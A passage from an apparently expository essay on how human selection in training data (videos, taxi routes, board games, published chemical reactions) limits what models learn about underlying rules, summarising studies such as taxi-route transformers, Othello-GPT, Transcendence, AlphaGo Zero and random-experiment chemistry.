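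The researchers then gave the model the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system and trained it further to predict the rest. A few examples should have been enough if the model had organised its knowledge around Newton's mechanics, but its predictions were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for short formulas to express its predictions in terms of mass and distance. The program found a different wrong formula in each of five samples, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). For comparison, the researchers trained another model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The same program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time.

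The orbits do contain evidence for the inverse-square part of the law. A planet that circles its star at distance r in time T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T². Kepler also found that T² is proportional to r³, so for some constant k

acceleration = 4π²r / (k · r³) = (4π²/k) · 1/r²

Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. Its acceleration is therefore 5.2/11.86², or 3.7%, of the Earth's, which matches the 1/5.2² that an inverse-square law predicts. Positions and times are enough for a learner built to work with accelerations. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues, in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data.

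For many planets, the transformer's input probably contained no usable information about mass, on which the force depends. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. A planet's mass does affect how much its star wobbles, but Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the transformer received positions in steps of about 0.014 times that distance. The other learner was given the masses, so the comparison is not quite fair. A better test would use acceleration instead of force, because the orbits determine acceleration.

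Missing masses can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which the transformer could have worked out from the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer applies a different law to each sample. The formulas may exaggerate the differences between laws. The cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so a formula like that describes predictions that barely change, and a search program may find a different formula each time it tries to fit noise. There is strong evidence that the transformer did not have Newton's law in a usable form, but weaker evidence that it had five other laws.

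One reason for the failure is the training task. Each simulated orbit is a repeating ellipse, and the transformer had access to the whole preceding sequence, so it could extend the ellipse without estimating a force. It also received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the cause of the failure in the learner's inductive biases, the kinds of rule that a learning method tends to adopt when several fit the data.

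### Same footage, different learner

Models also failed on simulations, so human selection cannot explain all the failures with Internet video. Some of the cause must lie in the learner. The most direct evidence for this comes from changing the learner while keeping the training data the same or similar.

*Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) describes a model that learns from ordinary colour video but represents a scene explicitly in three dimensions. The researchers trained it only on single objects hitting the ground. When they removed the ground, its predictions remained physically consistent, and when they added more objects, these collided realistically. They tested a fine-tuned version of Cosmos, a large video generator, with similar changes. Objects often stayed in the air after the ground was removed, and several objects merged into a single mass before they touched.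 The paper attributes these errors to the limits of working with flat images, and its own model's better results to the three-dimensional representation.

The order in which a model generates frames also matters. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models on puzzles, including Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a grid, and tested them on larger puzzles than any in training. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none. Models that generated one frame after another solved between 32% and 51%, and further training on their own videos raised this to between 38% and 74%. Sokoban is not mechanics, but its rules determine what happens next, and a model that generates frames in order can apply them one step at a time.

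*FloMo* (2026) trained a robot, partly on videos of people, to predict how points in a scene would move in three dimensions. The robot pulled a string in 7 of 10 attempts, although its training data showed that motion only in the videos of people. None of the competing methods, several of which predicted pixels, succeeded more than once. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the results suggest that the videos contained the motion and that methods trained to reproduce colours and textures had trouble separating it from the rest of the scene.

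### Whether watching is enough

Some argue that more video and better training objectives will lead models to the laws of physics. In their view, predicting the next frame of a falling glass requires some knowledge of falling, and language models learned grammar in a similar way, by predicting text. Motamed and colleagues lean towards this view despite their results. V-JEPA's performance after 128 hours of tutorials supports it, as does the steady improvement that Kang and colleagues found for new combinations of familiar elements. If the Internet contains nearly every element, combining them may be enough for most purposes.

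Supporters of this view have to explain why larger models and more data did not help outside the training range, and why a model that predicted orbits almost perfectly learned so little about forces. They can reply that the simulations were too narrow. A model trained only on ellipses can predict them without learning anything deeper, while one trained on falling apples, tides and comets might learn the single law that covers them all. That is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. Conditions that people seldom film would also still be rare in a larger collection of videos.

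Others think that passive prediction only teaches a model to match new scenes to old ones. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that current video generators capture regularities, such as objects generally falling, but do not enforce physical laws. The survey leaves open whether a model also needs to act. The argument for acting is that watching alone may not reveal causes. For example, someone who sees a lamp come on whenever a person enters the room can't tell whether the person or a timer switches it on, but could find out by pressing the switch.

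Sceptics have to explain why some passive learners do generalise. The three-dimensional simulator learned only from videos and still worked when the ground disappeared. V-JEPA's test videos were partly computer-generated and looked unlike the tutorials it trained on. Astronomers could not push a planet, but their observations were among Newton's main evidence for gravitation. Newton also brought assumptions from elsewhere, including laws of motion that people had tested on Earth. So a learner with the right assumptions can find a law in passive records. The dispute is largely about whether training on video can supply those assumptions or they have to come from a designer or from acting in the world.

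An experiment could measure how much of the problem comes from selection. Researchers could train one model on posted videos and an identical one on the same number of hours from fixed cameras left running in kitchens, streets and workshops, then test both on filmed experiments. If the second model did much better, people's choices about what to film and post would be limiting the first. If both models copied the most similar training example, better footage would not be enough to teach them the laws of motion.

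## Taxi routes and board games: records of people pursuing goals

This kind of comparison is easier to make with streets and board games, because researchers have the true street map or the rules of the game, and a computer can generate random journeys and games. They can train one model on the choices of people trying to reach a destination or win a game, train another on random choices, and check both against the real map or rules.

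### Three kinds of taxi journey

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with taxi rides in Manhattan. The records show where passengers got in and out but not the route taken, so the researchers calculated routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One set of routes followed the shortest path. A second set did the same after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, much as traffic alters travel times. A third set consisted of random walks.

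Each journey became a line of text with the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N NW NE E". Transformers learned to predict the next direction without being given a map. For new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of each model's routes were possible, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest available.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to show why legal moves are little evidence that a model tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full. Testing whether a model distinguishes two situations requires looking further ahead than the next move.

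Their first test uses two routes that lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so the same continuations are possible after both. The researchers had the model generate 30 continuations of one route, then checked whether it gave every turn in them a probability of at least 1% after the other route. The model failed if any turn fell below that threshold. Their second test uses routes to two different places and looks for continuations that are possible from only one of them. It measures what share of these continuations the model identifies, and what share of the ones it identifies are in fact possible from only one place.

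| Training journeys | Number | Same place, same continuations | Real differences detected | Detected differences that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The model trained on random walks could tell places apart almost perfectly, while the models trained on efficient routes mostly could not. Even the random-walk model treated two routes to the same place consistently only half the time.

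### Impossible streets and forced detours

The researchers also drew the maps that the models' routes implied. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and wrote a program to trace them. The program used real streets where it could, and invented a street only when a route called for a direction that did not exist at that point. The map for the random-walk model has streets labelled north-west that head east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to perfect routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes alone don't explain the model's errors.

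In another test, they replaced some of the model's turns with randomly chosen legal turns, as if the street ahead were closed, and let the model continue from there. The table shows how many routes remained possible.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | at least 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | at least 99% |
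| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The size of the training set implies that a shortest-path journey has about 38 turns on average. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about 32% of such journeys will include at least one. The share of routes that were possible fell by almost as much, 30 percentage points, so one detour was usually enough to make a route impossible.

### What efficient journeys leave out

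A driver on the shortest route never goes round the block or turns away from the destination. Training to predict the next turn reduces

loss = −Σ π(a) · ln m(a)

where π(a) is the share of recorded drivers in a given situation who take turn a, and m(a) is the probability the model gives that turn. The loss is lowest when m equals π. A legal turn that nobody takes should then get a probability of zero, exactly like a turn into a wall. After a detour, the model is also in a situation that no efficient driver would have reached, so it has no similar examples to follow.

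But the journeys contain more information about the streets than this suggests. The right turn to take depends on the destination, and a street appears in the data if it lies on the shortest path between any recorded pair of places. The 2.9 million journeys contain about 110 million turns, or roughly 11,000 per street. A learner that assumed the streets stay the same whatever the destination could probably recover nearly the whole map. The transformer had no such assumption built in, and training on shortest paths did little to produce one, because the transformer could predict efficient drivers' turns very well without it.

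The amount of data and the size of the model are unlikely to explain the difference on their own. The random-walk set contains about 39 times as much text as the shortest-path set, and the researchers used a larger model for it. But they also trained the larger model on the noisy shortest paths, which contain 14 times as much text as the exact ones, with hardly any benefit.

Changing the training task helps somewhat. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models trained to predict several turns ahead instead of one treated routes to the same place more consistently. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. This suits the task because the next internal state should depend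 on which intersection comes next.

### Having a map and keeping one's place on it

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same kinds of taxi model and reached a more favourable conclusion about random walks. They averaged the random-walk model's internal numbers over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each. To test whether these patterns affect the model's behaviour, they waited until a taxi was one move from its destination, then replaced the pattern for its true position with that of another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model usually chose the turn that would have been right from the false position.

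Similar measurements on all three kinds of training data show what each kind taught:

| Measured inside the model | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets for which a probe finds the next intersection | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
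| Typical error when steered in a chosen direction | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The last row covers the goal compass, Beckmann and colleagues' term for a model's internal representation of the direction to the destination. All three models have a fairly good one, but only the random-walk model also has a good map. The models trained on efficient journeys thus learned which way to head but little about the streets in between. How poor their maps appear depends partly on the method, since an earlier probe by Vafa and colleagues located the shortest-path model's taxi 91% of the time.

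Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model sometimes loses track of where the taxi is, which would explain its impossible streets even if its map is good. The model represents over 4,500 intersections as patterns in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can be stronger, and the model may propose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. Many of these errors don't lead to illegal turns, because the most similar patterns tend to belong to intersections with the same legal turns.

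The signal is weakest when a taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% of those in the routes used to draw the map. Random walks seldom take a taxi far in any direction, so their destinations are typically nine moves from the start, while the starts and destinations used for the map are typically 32 moves apart. Choosing turns at random removes the driver's purpose, but some situations are still rare in the resulting record, and the model fails in them.

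Beckmann and colleagues also question the test that uses two routes to the same place. The model correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs they inspected, yet it failed the test on 94 of them. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score dropped from 98% to 17%. The test therefore measures how well the model handles the rest of the journey, as well as whether it recognises the place. Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the usual score from 52% to 69%, so the model losing track of its position explains part of the failure, but much of it remains unexplained.

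Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. A map that the model can't use reliably is of limited value to a passenger who needs correct directions. The later study still shows that random journeys contain enough information to recover Manhattan's streets.

### Othello

Othello has exact rules too, and the first experiments of this kind used it. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "C5" and "D6". The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

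They trained one version of the model on games by tournament players and another on random legal games, then checked whether each version's most likely next move was legal. They also trained probes to read from each model's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. Vafa and colleagues later ran their own tests on the same two models.

| | Tournament games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
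| Games used for training | About 112,000 | 20 million |
| Illegal moves | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares the best probe read wrongly | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Same board, same continuations | 0% | 98% |
| Games still legal with 10% of moves replaced at random | 5% | 97% |

On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so both versions had learned a good deal about the board. Memorisation can't explain the success with random games, because when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, the model still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on a test set that included such games. They also altered the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

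These probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear ones had done badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work well if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model represents the board from the point of view of whoever is about to move, which helps it work out that player's legal moves. Researchers had first looked for the board in the terms people use to describe it, and so had underestimated how simply the model stored it.

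The random set was about 180 times as large as the tournament set, so the table does not show that random games are better in equal numbers. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model from scratch on 20,000 games of each type, and all seven made fewer illegal moves when trained on tournament games. GPT-2's illegal-move rate was 17.7% with tournament games and 26.8% with random ones. With 2 million random games, its rate was still 10.4%, and only the full set brought it below 0.1%. The very low error rate in the original experiment therefore required a huge number of games.

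Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on new games of the type it had trained on, so their results don't show which kind of game teaches the rules better. Tournament players choose among a few sensible moves in familiar positions, so a model can often name a legal move by imitating them. Random games reach much stranger positions. The detours of Vafa and colleagues take both models to strange positions, but the two models had trained on very different numbers of games. A fair experiment would train them on equal numbers of games and test both on the same random positions.

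### Illegal moves and bad moves

Skilled players avoid bad moves, so their games seldom show that such moves are legal. The rules of chess allow a player to give away the queen for nothing, but few good players do. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that a model trained to predict the next move of good players can't tell illegal moves from bad ones. Within a single position, this is the same problem that a model of taxi routes has with a turn that no driver takes. But the model can also learn from other positions, because the rule that bishops move diagonally holds for good and bad moves alike. A model that learned the general rule could apply it to moves that no player would choose.

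Balogh and Jelasity played against models to test whether they do this. They trained 24 chess models on random games, games by people and games by chess programs. Each model then played Black against an opponent that always made legal moves, and lost as soon as its preferred reply was illegal. The most effective opponent looked one move ahead and chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

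A chess model trained on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess site, apparently followed the rules by staying close to games that people play. When Balogh and Jelasity started games from openings in its training data, the strongest opponent forced it into an illegal move in nearly 40% of them. The rate was 97% for a model trained on 10 million random games and tested from openings in its own training data. When games began with 30 random moves by each side instead, the rate for the Lichess model rose to 86%. Even an opponent that moved at random drew an illegal reply from it in 50% of these games, compared with 11% from familiar openings.

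This is good evidence that human games gave the model a false appearance of knowing the rules, but it doesn't show that random games would have taught the rules better. The model trained on random games did badly even from random openings. Its training games also did little to teach it to play to win, and aimless play tends to make games longer, with more chances to make a mistake.

Some of the models learned from a list of every legal move in each position instead of the moves players chose. They still failed, often after the game had passed 150 moves, the longest length in the training data. So training on every legal move did not lead the models to learn a general rule either.

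As with the taxis, the models did not always use the information they had. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the board from each model's last layer. In one test, the opponent chose moves to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. Of the illegal moves the Lichess model made in this test, 81% were illegal even on the board as the probe read it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board representation has little effect on most of the models' moves. However, they probed only the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues and Beckmann and colleagues produced their effects by changing earlier layers, so a representation elsewhere in the network may matter more.

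### Outplaying the teachers

A record of people pursuing a goal may leave out much of the world, but a model trained on it can sometimes pursue the goal better than they did. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on Lichess games by weak players and tested them against the lower levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. One model had seen only games by players rated up to 1,000 and another only games by players rated up to 1,300, but both played at around 1,500.

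Plain imitation can't achieve this. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data and player i earns an average reward of Rᵢ. A perfect imitator chooses each move as often as the players do on average, so its reward is

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

which cannot exceed the reward of the best player. To do better, the model has to favour the most popular moves more strongly than the players did. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, τ, which changes the probability p(a) of each move to

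p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ)

where b runs over all the moves. Suppose players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of three blunders, each 20% of the time. At τ = 1, the model copies these proportions. At τ = 0.5, it plays the best move 57% of the time, and near zero it always does. The model is in effect taking a vote among the players, and their different mistakes cancel out.

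The vote fails if most of the players make the same mistake. If 60% fall for one tempting blunder and 40% find the best move, a model at low temperature will blunder every time. Zhang and colleagues think that a lack of variety also explains why a third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, these players' moves varied less than those of the weaker groups. That fits the theory, but three groups are too few to rule out other reasons, such as better players being harder to surpass.

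Lowering the temperature helped most in a few positions, where it prevented serious blunders. On average, it raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of a human expert. Voting removes errors that people don't share, but it can't produce a good move that nobody in the data considered.

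### Learning by playing oneself

Self-play can supply such moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without any human games. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability p(a) for each move and an estimate v of the result. Before each move, a search program tries out many continuations, guided by the network, and arrives at better probabilities π(a). When the game is over, training adjusts the network to reduce

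loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · ln p(a)

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (The full formula also has a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large.) The second part has the same form as the loss for predicting taxi drivers, except that π now comes from a search instead of from people. As the network improves, so does the search it guides, and the target improves with it.

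The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted the moves of human professionals better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. So accuracy at predicting human moves was a poor measure of how well a program played. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of human play and came to prefer some new variations. It was slow to learn about ladders, long chains of forced captures that people teach to beginners, which suggests that what is easy or striking for people may not be for a network.

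AlphaGo Zero trained with a program that supplied the legal moves and determined the winner, so it did not have to discover the rules. Its results are therefore evidence about choosing good moves in a known world, while the taxi and Othello experiments are about learning how the world works.

Self-play also leaves gaps. When a strong program plays a copy of itself, it explores positions that strong programs reach, and may never see a strange plan that would beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training an attacker against KataGo, a leading Go program that learned largely from self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, even though amateurs can beat it. As a player gets better at its goal, the record of its games becomes more selective, as it does with tournament players.

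### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI in general should follow the same path. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards. They argue that imitation can bring a system to roughly human competence in many fields, but that human data can't contain discoveries people haven't made. They expect future agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. Silver has since left DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

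Their argument also covers systems that learn from human ratings. If a person judges an answer before anyone has tried it, the system can't learn a better strategy that the person fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards that come from consequences. Someone who eats a cake, for example, has better evidence about the recipe than someone who only reads it. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated around 100 million more with a program that checks proofs.

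People still choose the environment and the reward. They decide that an agent should play Go, which sensors it has and what counts as success. An agent rewarded for tidying kitchens will learn where people keep plates but may never look at the beetle under the refrigerator. Human interests then affect what the agent encounters rather than which pictures a photographer keeps, but the resulting gaps could be very similar.

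Silver and Sutton accept that people should set the goals, and propose using users' feedback to determine which measured consequences count as a reward. This answers part of the objection. People may describe a falling glass wrongly or not at all, but when an agent drops one, they have chosen only the situation, not the outcome. An agent can also test what it is unsure of, such as whether a turn it has never taken is possible, much as scientists do with randomised experiments. But an agent pursuing only a reward for arriving quickly would have no reason to test the turn, and would end up producing the shortest-path data from which the taxi models learned so little.

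The choice is thus partly between exploring and pursuing a goal, whoever is doing it. The random walks were an easy way to explore, and they produced a much better map than the efficient routes did. They worked because the simulated Manhattan is small and a wrong turn does no harm. In a real city or laboratory, random actions would be slow and sometimes dangerous, and most would provide little information.

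There is still little direct evidence from systems that explore without human records. Fang (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, trained a small model on 100,000 random steps through an empty simulated room. A probe then identified which of four directions the agent was facing with 65% accuracy, compared with 55% for an untrained network, and explained about 30% of the variation in one of the agent's coordinates. The model had no human descriptions to learn from, and no goal distorted the agent's path, but it learned far less about its room than the random-walk transformer learned about Manhattan. That transformer was trained on millions of journeys, each with a start, a destination and compass directions that people had already defined.

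## Chemical reactions: which experiments scientists run

Chemists usually plan a reaction with a goal in mind and tend to reuse recipes that have worked before. The scientific record therefore reflects their habits and interests as well as the behaviour of molecules. Some chemists have run randomly chosen experiments in the laboratory and compared the results with those of experiments that people chose.

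### Popular ingredients

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied crystals called amine-templated metal oxides. Chemists make these crystals in a sealed vessel by heating metal compounds and water with an amine, an organic molecule that contains nitrogen. Different amines lead to different crystal structures, so one might expect chemists looking for new structures to try as many amines as possible.

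Chemists mostly used the same few amines. The Cambridge Structural Database, where publishers require chemists to deposit their crystal structures, contained 5,010 structures of this kind, made with 415 amines. Only 70 of those amines (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures. The distribution roughly follows a power law, a pattern that can arise when people copy what is already popular.

The database contains only successes, so Jia and colleagues also examined their own laboratory's notebooks. Over three years, three students had run 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, one family of such crystals. Nearly all were at pH 8, the value in an earlier published recipe.

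To test whether popular amines work better, the researchers selected 55 commercially available amines: 27 popular ones, 16 unpopular ones and 12 absent from the database. The groups did not differ significantly in price. For each amine, a computer picked ten random combinations of pH, from 1 to 8, and quantity, from 0.5 to 10 millimoles. Values near the published recipe were the most likely to be picked. Everything else stayed the same, including 24 hours of heating at 90 °C. The students ran 548 of these reactions without knowing which amines were popular. A reaction counted as a success only if it produced single crystals larger than about 0.01 mm, which is big enough for X-ray analysis.

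At least one reaction succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). This gives no sign that popular amines work better, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in favor of the others about a quarter of the time. The experiment rules out a large advantage for popular amines, but with so few tested, they could still be better by about ten percentage points. The experiment also covered only vanadium borates, while the popularity counts came from many kinds of metal oxide.

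### Training on chosen and random reactions

The notebooks record failures as well as successes, so the students' choices can be compared fairly cleanly with random ones. Jia and colleagues trained models to predict whether a reaction would succeed, using either 467 reactions the students had chosen or 370 random ones. Both sets used the same 37 amines. They then tested the models on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines; 41 of these reactions succeeded.

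| Learning method | Accuracy, human-chosen reactions | Accuracy, random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours | 51% | 79% |
| Two nearest neighbours | 69% | 71% |
| Logistic regression | 44% | 59% |
| Random forest | 51% | 61% |
| Naive Bayes | 63% | 57% |
| Linear support vector machine | 53% | 49% |
| Decision tree | 50% | 47% |

A nearest-neighbour model predicts a reaction's outcome from the outcomes of the most similar reactions in its training data. The best model trained on human choices scored 69%, while the best trained on random reactions scored 79% with about 20% fewer examples. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a successful reaction above a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model trained on human choices had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.80 for the one trained on random reactions.

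The students chose each pH before they knew the outcome, so their choice did not distort the success rate at that pH, just as selecting records by animal did not distort the share of beetles found indoors. But their choices left most pH values with hardly any records. pH was among the five features most closely related to success in the random set, but it was not in the top twenty in the human set because it hardly varied there.

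The full table is less one-sided than the two best scores. Training on random reactions gave better results with four of the seven methods, and the margin for two nearest neighbours was only two points. A model that always predicted failure would score 63%. The researchers seem to have chosen the best method for each training set by its score on the test reactions, which makes both of the best scores somewhat optimistic. The test conditions were also random, which favours the models trained on random conditions. Testing on reactions that chemists would choose next might give a different result.

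The two best models disagreed on 23 test reactions. The human-trained model predicted failure every time, but 16 of the reactions worked. Overall, it identified 46% of the successes, compared with 85% for the other model. Jia and colleagues connect this bias towards predicting failure with people's aversion to losses. A simpler explanation may be that the human-trained model based each prediction on the two most similar reactions in its training data. If a split between those two counts as a failure, the model will have this bias whoever chose the reactions.

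The researchers then ran 100 further reactions that one model expected to succeed and the other did not. For six amines, only the randomly trained model predicted successes that the other did not. Of the 60 reactions run with these amines, 26 worked, including at least one for each amine. For two other amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not. The human-trained model was right in 16 of 20 cases, and the randomly trained model in 12 of 20. Training on random data therefore helped the model find successes with more amines, but did not make its positive predictions more reliable.

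### Copying the literature

A larger set of published reactions does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) studied the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, which uses palladium to join two ring-shaped pieces of molecule. The chemist must choose a base and a solvent that suit the two pieces. They collected 16,748 published examples, sorted the bases and solvents into classes, and trained neural networks to predict which ones the chemists had used. They compared the networks with a rule that always names the most popular class.

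| Task | Popularity rule | Best of their standard networks |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 classes | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| Solvent, 6 classes | 29.8% | 51.7% |
| Solvent, 13 classes | 29.7% | 43.3% |
| Solvent among the top three of 6 classes | 75.5% | 81.2% |

Beker and colleagues conclude that the networks did not do significantly better than the rule. That is fair for bases, but the 22-point gain on solvents is substantial. However, these scores measure agreement with what chemists chose, not whether they chose well. A network could gain points by learning which solvents are customary for particular kinds of molecule.

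Another of their tests examines the chemistry more directly. They found 316 pairs of reactions that joined the same two pieces under different conditions, with yields (the percentage of the possible product that a reaction delivers) more than 10 percentage points apart. Three models from earlier research picked the better conditions 35.4%, 47.0% and 51.3% of the time, so none clearly beat chance. The popularity rule scored 43.7%, possibly below chance because chemists are more likely to publish a second set of conditions when it improves on the usual one.

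Beker and colleagues tried many kinds of network and ways of describing molecules, so the data are probably a large part of the problem. The researchers suggest that chemists look up a similar reaction and copy its conditions, or use whatever is on the shelf. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, found further evidence of habit in a pharmaceutical company's electronic notebooks. Their models' top three suggestions included the chemists' actual choice about 90% of the time, but the models needed regular retraining because the chemists' choices changed over the years, even though the laws of chemistry had not.

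### Successes without failures

Unpublished failures distort the data in a different way, because chemists choose the pH before they know the result but decide whether to publish based on it. If they publish every success and no failures, the literature contains only reactions that worked, and a model trained on it has no direct evidence of what separates them from reactions that fail.

Suppose the literature contains 80 successful reactions at pH 8, 40 at pH 6, 10 at pH 4 and none at pH 2. At least two different worlds could have produced this record:

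| pH | Published successes | World A: attempts | World A: success rate | World B: attempts | World B: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 80% | 160 | 50% |
| 6 | 40 | 100 | 40% | 80 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 50% |

In world A, the reaction stops working as the pH falls. In world B, it works equally well at every pH, but chemists rarely try low values. As with the photographed beetles, no model can distinguish the two worlds using only the record.

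Even a few published failures would help. If chemists in world A published one failure in ten, the literature would also contain 2 failures at pH 8, 6 at pH 6, 9 at pH 4 and 10 at pH 2. The apparent success rates would be 98%, 87%, 53% and 0%. The first three are too high, but the rates rank the pH values correctly, and the zero at pH 2 is correct. The odds ratios between pH values also remain correct, as they did for the dogs and beetles, if chemists are equally likely to publish a failure at each pH.

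Real chemical databases contain some poor results, but *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* reports that yields for this coupling, another common reaction, tend to be high in both patents and papers. The best measurement of the missing failures comes from psychology. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of ordinary papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the result. Positive results made up 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Part of the gap may be because researchers use Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

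### Training with failed reactions

Some methods try to work without recorded failures. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats published high-yield reactions as successes and everything else as unknown. It then looks for unknown reactions that are probably failures and adds them to the training data. The researchers tested this by removing data from complete sets of results to imitate the bias of the literature. Their method significantly improved models trained on what was left. However, it still has to assume something about how untested reactions differ from published ones, and a simulated bias may fit that assumption better than the real one does.

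Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, used failures directly to train a language model. The model had already learned from American patents to predict the products of reactions, and they tuned it on reactions in which a new atom or group attaches to one of several places on a ring. The failures were products with the attachment in the wrong place, which a computer can generate for this type of reaction. The researchers trained a second model to distinguish successes from failures and used its outputs as rewards for the first. The table gives the share of successful reactions in a test set for which the first model predicted the right product.

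| Successes available for tuning | Tuning on successes only | Tuning with rewards and 748 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With only 22 successes, ordinary tuning did not improve the model, and using failures added nearly four points. But with 220 successes, ordinary tuning did better than the method with failures, so the extra 198 successes helped far more than the 748 failures. On real laboratory results, the gains from using failures were also small, from 61.0% to 64.4% with few successes and from 87.7% to 89.1% with all of them.

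A model also learns more from some failures than from others. Toniato and colleagues say that pairing ingredients with random, unrelated products teaches it little, and that the useful failures involve products a chemist might plausibly have expected. Lee adds that an experiment can fail because someone carried it out badly, and that training on it could then make a model worse.

### Laboratories that choose experiments

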